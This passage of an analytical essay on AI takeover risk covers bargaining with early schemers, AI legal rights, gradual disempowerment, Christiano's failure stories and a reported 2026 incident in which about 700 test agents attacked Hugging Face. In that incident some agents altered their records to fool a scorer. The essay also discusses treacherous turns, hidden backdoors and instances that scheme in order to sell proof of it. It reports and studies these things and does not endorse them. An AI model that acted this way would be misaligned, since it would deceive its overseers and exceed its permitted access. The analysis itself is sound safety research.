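Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that control of the future is worth 100 units to whoever has it. Without a deal, an early AI has a 1% chance of taking over and a later AI has a 30% chance, which leaves people in control with a probability of 69%. Refusing a deal is therefore worth 1 unit to the early AI and 69 to people. With a deal, the early AI gives up its attempt and helps with safety research, which cuts the later AI's chance to 10%. If people keep control, they owe the early AI 5 units, but the AI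 only half believes that they will pay. The deal is then worth

to the AI: 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.25
to people who do pay: 0.9 × (100 − 5) = 85.5

Both sides gain, because the AI would accept anything above 1/0.45, or about 2.2 units, and people could offer up to about 23. If the AI thought there was only a 4% chance that people would keep their word, it would want about 28 units, and no offer would suit both sides. A stronger AI would also want more. If the early AI had a 25% chance of taking over, it would want about 56 units, but people could offer at most 50.

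Now suppose that only 40% of the AI's instances honour the deal, and that this achieves 40% of the original reduction in takeover risk. The risk then falls from 31% to 22.6%, instead of to 10%. If people can't tell which instances complied and give up the full 5 units, the deal is worth 0.774 × 95, or about 73.5, to them. That is still better than the 69 they would get without a deal, but most of the gain from full compliance is lost. If fewer than about 17% of the instances complied, people would be better off without the deal.

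### The case for trading with a coherent agent

An early schemer might accept a modest offer because its alternatives are poor. Redwood Research calls an AI "early" if its chance of gaining significant control of the future is no more than about 1%. Such an AI can expect a more capable model to replace it soon. It could help its successor take over and hope for a reward, but the two can't agree on terms in advance, and different training may give the successor different goals. It could also try to pass on its goals by interfering with the successor's training, but its developer failed to align it while working openly, and the AI might do no better working in secret. It can negotiate with people now because, unlike the successor, they already exist.

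Deals require the least from people when the AI's goal is easy to satisfy, such as when it cares about its own well-being or a near-term cause like animal welfare. The hypothetical single-goal agent is more demanding because it always wants more computing power, but it should still prefer a good chance of a small share to a 1% chance of everything. If people know its goal, they also know what to offer it, and it will wait as long as the computing power arrives within its thirty years.

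Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, extend the case for trade from single deals to the whole relationship between people and AI. They argue that current law puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. A company owns its AI and has every reason to shut down or reprogram one with the wrong goals, so the AI has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act against it more forcefully. Each side ranks the possible outcomes in the same order:

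1. It attacks while the other side stays peaceful.
2. Both stay peaceful.
3. Both attack.
4. It stays peaceful while the other side attacks.

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would prefer peace.

Some obvious legal remedies don't change this. A pact between people and AI not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the victim of a breach wouldn't survive to sue. Threatening AI systems with punishment would add little deterrence, because they already expect people to switch them off. A right not to be shut down would benefit AI systems only by making people equally worse off, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable.

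Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power. Each contract would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. An attack would end all future trade, so if this trade is valuable enough, each side prefers mutual peace to any other outcome. But attacking may still be the best response to an attack, so peace also requires each side to expect the other to remain peaceful.

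### Whether a stronger AI would keep its promise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject a more ambitious kind of deal in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. People would let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return it would promise to spend a large part of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break its promise. People have an instinct for honour because a good reputation was useful to their ancestors, who dealt with the same people again and again. Training is unlikely to produce the same instinct in an AI, and once the AI is a superintelligence, nobody can punish it.

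Yudkowsky and Soares consider a case where both sides badly want a deal. A reckless developer is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the young AI. Even if the young AI could bind itself to a promise, people couldn't tell that promise from a lie, or from a sincere promise that the AI would later think foolish. They compare the problem to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. Buying makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80%. If you can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, the honest ones may lose the sale too. If the dishonest ones can also tell that you know nothing about cars, they will bring you the broken ones.

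Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work designed a program called FairBot that could, in theory, solve this problem. It reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is quite different. Two superintelligences might be able to check each other this way, but people can't read an AI's parameters well enough to know what it will do when it is much more capable.

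This is a strong argument against relying on any promise that an AI has to keep after it has gained power. It is much weaker against the deal with CoCo-Q, in which the AI acts first, while it is weak, and people pay later. Redwood Research also expects a powerful AI with ambitious goals to ignore offers and try to take over. The two sides therefore mainly disagree about whether there will be a long enough period when AI is capable enough to have something valuable to sell but still unlikely to win a conflict. If AI improves very quickly, that period might be too short to negotiate anything.

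Coherence doesn't make an agent's promises safer to rely on. An agent with a single goal might promise people half of its computing power and later keep all of it because its goal has stayed the same. An agent whose goals change over time could also break a promise, even one it meant when it made it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest thinking of a weak AI and its much smarter later version as different people, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

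An AI also has reasons to distrust people. As with the honest tests for fitness-seekers, it may mistake a genuine offer for a trick. It also usually forgets a negotiation once it ends, while the developers keep what they learned. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton for companies to attach a credible "honest" label to real offers and compensate AI systems they had deceived in safety tests. This would build trust, but a company that gave up deception altogether would lose many useful tests, including ones that show how a model acts when it thinks the stakes are real. Paying immediately, in a form that people can't take back, requires less trust.

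### When AI no longer needs people

Trade can keep the peace only while each side has something the other wants. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what happens as AI comes to need people less. Biologists use "mutualism" for a relationship that benefits both partners. In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, of which people get a share x. The AI's output is

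κ(1 − x) if x is at least x̄
θκ(1 − x) if x is less than x̄

Here κ is the AI's capability, and x̄ is the share needed to maintain people's labour, institutions and infrastructure. The fraction θ measures the AI's independence from people, which is 0 if it can produce nothing without them and 1 if it doesn't need them.

An AI that doesn't care about people compares κ(1 − x), its output from cooperating, with θκ, its output from taking everything and working alone. Capability appears on both sides and cancels out, so the AI will give people at most 1 − θ, however capable it is. Let x_h be the share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. The central theorem says that some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other if and only if

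θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

For example, suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In the model's formula, people then need only 20% of all resources to be as well off as before. Let x̄ be 0.1. If θ is 0.6, the AI would give up as much as 40%, so a deal is possible. If θ rises to 0.85, it would give up at most 15%, which is less than the 20% people need.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer people only the 10% needed to keep them working. In this example, people's welfare is 1 − e^(−5x), so they would get about 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI. They would still accept if a breakdown in relations would halve their earlier welfare to 0.32. Bargaining only ensures that people do no worse than they would if it failed, so a peaceful, voluntary agreement can leave them worse off than if nobody had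 built AI.

People also have leverage if they can do damage. Suppose they could destroy the equivalent of 30% of the AI's maximum output. Even a fully independent AI would then rather leave them 20% than fight. If its capability tripled while the damage stayed the same, they could destroy only 10% of its maximum output, and the threat would no longer secure the share they need.

After that, people depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni measures this by the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to people's welfare rather than to its own output. For a fully independent AI, the weight must be at least

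κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

With x_h at 0.2, the weight is about 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. These numbers depend on the units of measurement. The weight approaches 1 only if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing faster than people's. For an AI with a goal it can fully satisfy, much less care might be enough.

Mohseni's model assumes but doesn't show that AI becomes more independent as it grows more capable, and Mohseni acknowledges that people might keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for. Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful. They argue that even when AI is better at every job, people may still have a comparative advantage, because AI labour may be too valuable to use on some work. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something, and what they add must also be worth more than the share they need. If several groups offer the same service, they will undercut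 one another, so they won't receive its full value.

Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) also reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In his simple model, which draws on classic economic ideas about constraining rulers, a superintelligence that wants to acquire things stops short of full predation under "surprisingly weak conditions". This is compatible with Mohseni's result, since an AI could refrain from taking everything and still leave people worse off than before.

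The models of Mohseni and of Salib and Goldstein treat the AI side as one party that responds to what it stands to gain or lose. This assumption suits the single-goal agent, but it is less clear what happens when the AI side consists of many merely expansive agents.

### Who is the other party?

Suppose a vendor's safety team is worried about the habit bundle, which restarts any copy that stops in the middle of a job. The team offers one copy free computing time if it leaves stopped copies alone, and the copy agrees. It isn't clear who has made the promise because, as Transformer points out, an agreement with one chat instance, persona or account may not bind the others.

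- **An instance** is one running copy. It can keep a promise within its own conversation, but it may not exist tomorrow.
- **A persona** is a pattern of behaviour that a model shows in some contexts. Redwood Research worries about models that scheme in one context and care only about an immediate reward in another, so that the schemer's promise means nothing to the reward-seeker.
- **A model** is the set of weights that all the copies share. Agreeing to something in a conversation doesn't change those weights.
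- **A lineage** also includes versions that the vendor hasn't built yet, with habits that nobody has seen.

With the single-goal agent, this matters less. If all its copies want the same outcome and have the same information, they will reach the same conclusion about whether to keep a promise. Redwood Research suggests telling later copies about the deal by adding a summary to their prompts or training the model on documents about the negotiation. The same training might also get the habit bundle to keep the deal, but by teaching it a new habit, which the vendor could have done without offering it anything.

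Contract rights would also affect the two kinds of agent differently. A coherent agent with property can consider what it would lose in a conflict. The habit bundle would be able to hold more resources, but nothing in it compares the value of future trade with the value of an attack. Legal rights could therefore help it expand without making it more peaceful.

Selection can also undo a deal. Mohseni considers AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose an aligned variant leaves 20% of its resources to people, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch the misaligned variant 30% of the time and take half of its resources, it keeps 85% on average, compared with the aligned variant's 80%, so it spreads. If monitors catch it half the time, it keeps only 75% and dies out. Likewise, versions that ignore a promise will outgrow versions that give up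 resources to keep it, unless the payment for keeping it or the penalty for breaking it makes up the difference.

### Small deals with incoherent agents

Incoherence doesn't rule out every deal. A deal requires at least that the agent behaves better when people make an offer than when they don't, and that its behaviour depends on whether people keep their side of the deal. Neither condition requires the agent to have the same goal in every context. Alexa Pan, a researcher who studies deals with AI, told Transformer that the only prerequisite is that AI systems "act like they're able to make deals".

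For example, a developer could offer an agent an hour of computing time, to use on any task it likes, for revealing a backdoor it has hidden in the company's code. An engineer can check the answer and the developer can provide the computing time that same day. The deal can work even if another copy would have refused, or if this copy would act on a different drive tomorrow. But if the agent would respond the same way even after people had repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised, the offer is just a prompt that happens to work. It may still be useful, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation when more is at stake.

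Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested a deal with Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's 2024 model, by giving it the chance to object openly to tasks it disliked instead of deceiving them. As Transformer reports, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. However, the offer of money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The model clearly responded to having another option, but there is little sign that it responded to the payment. Its successors are much more capable and may behave differently.

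Kludges pose a further problem because their abilities are tied to their drives. A deal that has a kludge work toward a new goal may put it in a situation unlike any in its training, where it performs worse. A developer could reduce this risk by including practice deals in training. But an agent with very short-sighted drives may not want anything that people can give it later.

Rewards for evidence could also backfire. If a company pays $5,000 for each proof of past scheming, an AI could scheme, keep the proof and sell it. A coherent agent might work this out for itself. Among merely expansive agents, the same behaviour could become common if vendors kept building on the versions that earned the most.

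### Which deals survive

How much coherence a deal requires depends on what people want from the agent. Suppose an agent has 20 instances that act independently. If each has a 10% chance of revealing good evidence of misalignment in return for payment, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If people want useful work, each instance that complies contributes some. But a promise not to take over may fail if even one instance breaks it. If each has a 95% chance of keeping the promise, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

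Real instances of an agent are not independent. Copies of the habit bundle respond alike to the same situation, so they might all keep a promise for years and then all break it when something unfamiliar happens. Copies of the single-goal agent might also all break a promise at the same time, once they judged that they would gain by it.

| What people buy | Coherent agent | Merely expansive agent |
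|---|---|---|
| Evidence that people can check and pay for at once | Possible if the payment outweighs what the agent loses by revealing itself | Possible with a single instance |
| Work that is easy to check | Possible | Possible, but new incentives may make the work worse |
| Work that people can check only years later | Possible if the agent trusts people to pay and expects them to detect cheating | Doubtful, since instances may comply unevenly and may not respond to distant rewards |
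| A promise not to take over | Lasts only while keeping it is worth more than breaking it | No instance can speak for the rest |

Immediate, verifiable exchanges are therefore the most promising kind with either agent, though a coherent one may demand more in return. An AI that admits to scheming gives its developers a reason to retrain it or withdraw it from use, and Peter Salib told Transformer that this could leave the AI worse off even if the deal goes to plan. An incoherent agent doesn't weigh that risk, but its confession may also be less valuable. Redwood Research warns that a model might agree to a deal for no particular reason, without ever having sabotaged anything, and recommends compensating only AI systems that really were scheming and can help. A working backdoor in the company's code is good evidence whichever kind of agent reveals it, but a confession that the agent was planning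 to take over isn't good evidence from an incoherent agent, which might say the opposite in its next conversation.

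## Sudden takeover or gradual loss of control

A promise not to take over is worth having only if AI might otherwise seize control on purpose, as many researchers fear. In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize decisive control in a short, largely coordinated move, perhaps after pretending to cooperate for a long time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different danger, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. This involves no attack, but the loss could be just as permanent.

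*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. They might still be numerous and well off. By contrast, a country that hands its tax office to software gives up some influence but can reverse the decision as long as enough people still know how to run a tax office.

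### What a sudden takeover requires

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, breaks the argument for an AI catastrophe into premises and gives each a rough probability. Carlsmith first put the overall risk by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised this to more than 10%. The sudden version of the argument relies on four premises:

1. An AI has a goal that reaches far into the future, and controlling the world would help it achieve that goal.
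2. The AI is patient, so it behaves well until an attempt to take over is likely to succeed.
3. Its instances act together when the time comes.
4. Together they are capable enough to defeat people who resist.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how training might produce the long-range goal. A neural network could learn to plan towards a goal it represents internally, and that goal could apply far beyond the tasks the network was trained on.

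Such a goal makes waiting worthwhile. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over now and would have a 40% chance in two years, but there is a 30% chance that its developers will replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% chance, so it waits. Its abilities grow gradually over those two years, but its behaviour stays the same and then changes all at once.

The first premise fails for a kludge such as the habit bundle, because it has no overall goal that controlling the world would serve. The assumption of patience also fails, because a habit is triggered whenever its situation comes up, even if acting later would work better. A dangerous habit should therefore often show itself early, while the agent is still too weak to do much harm, unless the situation that triggers it hasn't yet come up.

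The premise about capability still holds, since it concerns what AI systems can do, not what they want. The premise about coordination holds in part. Copies of the bundle can all do the same thing at once, such as break a promise, but they won't necessarily divide a complicated plan among themselves.

Fitness-seekers, which aim at reward, deployment or some other sign of doing well, fall somewhere in between. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares them with a "classic schemer", which can get what it wants only by controlling the whole world's resources. Many fitness-seekers want something that people could give them using few resources. They often can't wait long, because their episode or task will soon end. An instance that wants reward for itself might report another instance to get it. Developers would therefore probably see signs of trouble before a fitness-seeker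 became dangerous, although the signs might never be alarming enough to make them stop.

A fitness-seeker could still attempt a takeover if it were capable enough. Redwood Research expects that, at some point, seizing control would become the most reliable way for an AI to secure even a modest reward. If the AI could win within the time it cares about, it wouldn't need a goal that extends decades ahead. Capability can therefore partly make up for the lack of a long-range goal, so incoherence offers less protection as AI systems become more powerful.

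Fitness-seekers could also contribute to a catastrophe without leading it. Because they are easy to satisfy, a schemer or an ambitious person might get their help by offering them what they want. They might also do what Redwood Research calls "Potemkin work", which looks good in every way people are likely to check. This would probably hurt safety research more than research on making AI more capable, because developers can quickly test whether a new model is more capable. A company might then build very powerful AI with safety plans that merely look sound.

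### How people could lose control without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work, so they have to meet people's needs, and nobody has yet seen how they behave without that dependence.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of income goes to workers. People can buy things largely because they earn wages, and they earn wages because someone needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff or close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. Training will also decline before AI is ready to do the work, since few people will spend years learning a job they expect to disappear. In a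 simplified model in the paper, wages first rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete, so the early rise could be misleading.

People could get richer while losing control of the economy. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people direct falls from 70% to 14%. Their spending doubles, but their share of influence over what the economy produces falls by four-fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Their disempowerment could become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and other necessities.

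Culture has so far depended on people in a similar way. Ideas have spread through human minds, so an ideology that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. AI could remove this limit by creating, passing on and even consuming cultural products itself. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models learned from those texts. A few lines of prompting were enough to produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern of behaviour can spread between models without anyone planning it.

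States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that loses the support of its soldiers may fall, and officials can refuse orders. The governments of some oil-rich states already depend less on their citizens' taxes, and can use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens even less. It might also be able to stop protests before they began.

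The obvious remedy for each problem may make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people no longer need jobs, but they rely on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Companies that profit from AI will also use some of their money to influence laws and public opinion.

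Gradual loss of control doesn't require an AI that wants power. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked and every user had a sensible reason for asking. The habit bundle could easily contribute to it. A client lets it handle purchasing because it does the job well, then closes the purchasing department, and a year later has nobody who could take the work back. A perfectly obedient coherent agent would have the same effect. Whether agents are coherent therefore matters much less to the gradual threat model than to the sudden one.

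Evidence about individual users is only indirectly relevant. *Who's in Charge* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with language models, for example when what someone produces with an AI no longer reflects their values. If such human-AI teams produced more than people working alone, competition could fill the economy with work that reflects human values poorly. According to the paper, the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear is more permanent, structural and pervasive. Bad outcomes in individual conversations don't show that a society is losing control of its institutions.

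### Would people notice and stop it?

A gradual loss of control gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and could use powerful AI to help solve it. A sudden takeover is more urgent, because people may not see it coming until it is too late and will then face opponents who are trying to win. The essay also warns that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

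*Memetic Capture* (2026) replies that people judge cultural change by preferences that culture itself shapes. If AI gradually changes what people want, they may never feel that they have lost anything, and so may not want to resist. This is plausible but hard to test, because a public that doesn't complain about AI-made culture might have lost its independence or might just like what it gets. The reply is weaker for the economy, because people notice when they lose their jobs.

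Honest AI advisers could help by warning people about changes they would otherwise miss. But a company that keeps its human managers on its own still loses to competitors that don't, even if all of them know where this is leading. AI could help with this too, by drafting agreements and checking that everyone keeps to them. Much would then depend on whose interests the advisers serve. An AI that serves a ministry might help it grow, even when the minister and the voters would prefer it to shrink.

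A different criticism is that these scenarios make society too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, points out that their feedback loops only make matters worse. In reality, people form movements, pass laws and sometimes fight, and their reactions depend on what they believe as well as on what is happening. If enough customers believe their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a similar break in society, caused by people expecting very advanced AI that has not yet arrived.

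This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it doesn't make the future safe. Conflict over AI could slow its spread, or it could lead governments to hand their armies to AI sooner. The British monarchy is a mixed precedent. The government still acts in the king's name, although he has hardly any say in what it does, and people might be left with similarly empty authority. But kings lost their power partly through a civil war and an execution, so the long decline included some sudden events.

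A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* suggested that corrigibility would solve the problem. This might be true of an AI that actively helps people stay in charge, but it is doubtful for one that merely doesn't resist correction. The client that closed its purchasing department can switch the habit bundle off at any time, but can't manage without it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

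### Christiano's two failure stories

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already described both a slow and a fast loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). The slow story starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded.

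In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes society much better at hitting measurable targets, while careful human reasoning improves far less. A police force that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safe may end up suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. People will correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually the system becomes so complicated that they need AI to do the correcting, and they have to judge that AI by simple measures too. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and people may be getting richer throughout.

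In the second story, "going out with a bang", training may turn up influence-seeking patterns of thought, which will score well for the same reason that schemers do. Christiano is unsure how common these patterns would be. Many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, which makes it more likely. But training changes a system gradually, and it might produce roughly the right goal before the system is clever enough to seek influence effectively.

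Once influence-seeking patterns exist, they are hard to remove. If developers give more power to systems that seem well behaved, influence-seekers can best gain power by seeming well behaved. Developers will also need AI to search for influence-seekers, and some of the systems doing the search may be influence-seekers themselves. Christiano notes that the problem is the same whether the patterns are inside one computer or spread across an economy of interacting agents.

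In the comments, John Maxwell raised the case of an AI in a boat-racing game that collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. He asked why, if influence is useful for nearly any goal, the AI didn't finish the race to win people's trust so that they would leave the game running. Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that arises during training "by virtue of selection", and partly by chance, rather than about an AI that is given a goal and finds that influence is the best way to achieve it.

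According to this reply, the start of the story doesn't require instrumental convergence, because a pattern can spread through its effects, as the habit bundle's request for more budget does. But later parts of the story require more than selection. Christiano's influence-seekers understand their situation, behave well while doing so benefits them, and change course when they could do better in the aftermath of a disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, pointed out that this closely matches the older idea of a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to betray people. Selection can explain where an influence-seeker comes from, but a merely expansive agent wouldn't plan such a betrayal.

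Control could break down without a planned takeover. In Christiano's account, a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might expose a few automated systems to conditions unlike any in their training, causing them to fail. Their failures create strange conditions for other systems, which fail as well, and frightened people make matters worse.

A simple model shows how gradual change can make such a sudden collapse possible. Suppose 20 other systems rely on each automated system, and a failure has a 4% chance of spreading to each of them. One failure then causes 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 further failures on average. Those cause 0.8 times as many again, and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 failures including the first. Suppose automation then spreads until 30 systems rely on each one. A failure now causes 1.2 others on average, and a single failure has about a one in three chance of starting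 a cascade that keeps growing until it runs out of systems to affect. No individual system has changed, and an economy could pass from the first state to the second without anyone noticing, because it works normally until something fails.

Christiano thinks the main difference from an ordinary accident is that people would afterwards face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of. Recovery might be easier with merely expansive agents, since none of them would plan to prevent it. It could still be impossible if people could no longer produce food or electricity without the failed systems, or if the agents' habits, such as restarting stopped copies, got in the way of repairs.

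Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would therefore police one another. By analogy, the world's leaders could all launch coups at once, but are unlikely to unless they can coordinate. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that strong coordination isn't always necessary, since many Chinese generals became warlords when central authority collapsed in the early twentieth century. Ngo later became less confident in Christiano's story because it left out what the failing systems would do and why people couldn't deal with them one at a time.

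Ngo's objection depends on AI systems acting to protect what they have. An agent that is only a bundle of habits has a lot to lose if it controls a large budget, but it doesn't consider this when it acts, so it has no general reason to prevent a collapse. Incoherence therefore makes a planned betrayal less likely but also removes a possible safeguard against collapse.

Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, thought some readers had wrongly concluded that AI would never take control by force. Christiano agreed that force matters in the second story. He added that the gradual stage might still last only about a year, because AI could be progressing very fast by then, and that in the middling case he expected people to solve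 the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Slow winners and sudden breakdowns

A coherent agent need not take over suddenly. The single-goal agent has thirty years, and if it tried to seize computing power by force, it could fail and lose everything. It might do better to keep winning contracts until people depended on it too much to overrule it. From outside, this would look much like gradual disempowerment, except that the agent would respond to attempts to reverse the process.

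Such an agent doesn't need a harmful goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the same end state from a single agent that has no competitors and whose objective includes human welfare. Being overruled hinders the agent whatever it wants. If its objective counts people's welfare but not their power to overrule it, it loses little by slowly taking that power away while keeping them comfortable.

Conversely, a loss of control can end abruptly even if the agents lack coherence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a loss of control in which small disruptions wear down a society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. The cascade in Christiano's second story can work this way.

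| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | A schemer behaves well until it expects to win, and then its instances act together | A patient agent gains contracts, access and trust until nobody can overrule it |
| **Merely expansive** | Many systems fail together after a shock, and people can't recover without them | Each renewal moves a little more work and authority from people to AI |

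Searching for hidden goals could help against both kinds of coherent agent but would find nothing in agents that are merely expansive. Manual backups, and staff who can do the work without AI, would help against both a cascade and a slow loss of skills. They would be less useful against a schemer that planned for them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents working for OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to break into programs through specified weaknesses. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research's chief scientist. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026)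 found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answers obtained by cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

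The agents organized themselves quickly. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent refused to take part because it recognized the activity as malicious.

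This is strong evidence that hundreds of instances can coordinate without a shared long-term goal. The agents had similar short-term aims and a way to talk to each other. About 95% of those involved in the attack were instances of the same unreleased model, so they tended to react alike. A takeover argument therefore doesn't need to assume a shared long-term goal to explain how instances could work together.

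The incident also fits poorly with the idea that fitness-seekers are selfish. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't give up its chance of passing to help other agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often helped their peers even when this did nothing for their own tasks. One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators didn't study how the behaviour arose.

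The agents planned, shared out work and pursued one aim for days. Over that short period they were fairly coherent, individually and as a group. The incident is therefore better evidence about fitness-seeking agents with short-term aims than about kludges whose drives conflict.

There is much less evidence that the agents were patient. Cotra notes that they weren't trying very hard to hide from people, although some tried to alter their records to fool the scorer. By the morning of 12 July many of their runs had ended, including the runs of all the central coordinators the investigators had identified. The agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer, and the attack faded. An AI with a long-term goal would have had a reason to make sure its project outlasted those runs.

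Cotra nonetheless thinks that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She worries that future agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and draw newer, more capable models into it. As the company handed over more of its work, the operation could gain control of the company, and later of the governments that relied on its models. Her warning about coordination is reasonable, but the incident gives little support to the premises about a long-range goal and patience, and it is hard to say how large a step those would be.

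The findings about motives are also tentative. The records were so long that the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, and instances of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caution that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

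### How the risk changes with the probability of coherence

Let c be the probability that the most influential AI agents turn out to be coherent. If they are, let s₁ be the chance that people permanently lose control suddenly and g₁ the chance that they lose it gradually. Let s₀ and g₀ be the same chances if the agents are merely expansive. Counting each catastrophe only once, under the way in which people first lose control for good, the total risk is

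R = c(s₁ + g₁) + (1 − c)(s₀ + g₀)

The following numbers are invented only to show how the parts interact. Suppose coherent agents bring a 20% chance of a sudden loss of control and a 5% chance of a gradual one. Suppose merely expansive agents bring a 4% chance of a sudden loss, mostly from cascading failures, and a 40% chance that people gradually lose meaningful influence to them. If there is then a 30% chance that people can never regain that influence, the chance of a permanent gradual loss is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%.

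| Probability of coherence | Sudden loss | Gradual loss | Total risk | Sudden share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.8% | 6.4% | 23.2% | 72% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 8.5% | 20.5% | 59% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 40% |

As the probability of coherence falls from 80% to 20%, the risk of suddenly losing control falls by more than half, while the risk of gradually losing it rises by about two thirds. The total risk falls by only about a quarter. Someone who became convinced that AI agents will be incoherent would therefore have more reason to change which dangers they prepare for than to stop worrying.

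The result depends heavily on whether people could recover from a gradual loss of influence. Honest AI advisers and public resistance could cut the chance of never recovering from merely expansive agents from 30% to 5%. In that case, making coherence less likely lowers the total risk from 21.2% to 9.8%. If competition and dependence instead raise that chance to 60%, making coherence less likely raises the total risk from 25.6% to 27.4%. With the other numbers unchanged, the two kinds of agent are equally dangerous when the chance of never recovering is about 53%, and merely expansive agents are more dangerous above that level.

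## Whether incoherent agents would stay incoherent

The formula for total risk treats c, the probability that the most influential agents are coherent, as a fixed number. But incoherence might be temporary, in which case the lower risk of a planned takeover would be temporary too. Suppose coherent agents have a 20% chance each year of permanently displacing merely expansive ones. The chance that merely expansive agents still dominate after ten years is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the yearly chance is 2%, it is about 82%.

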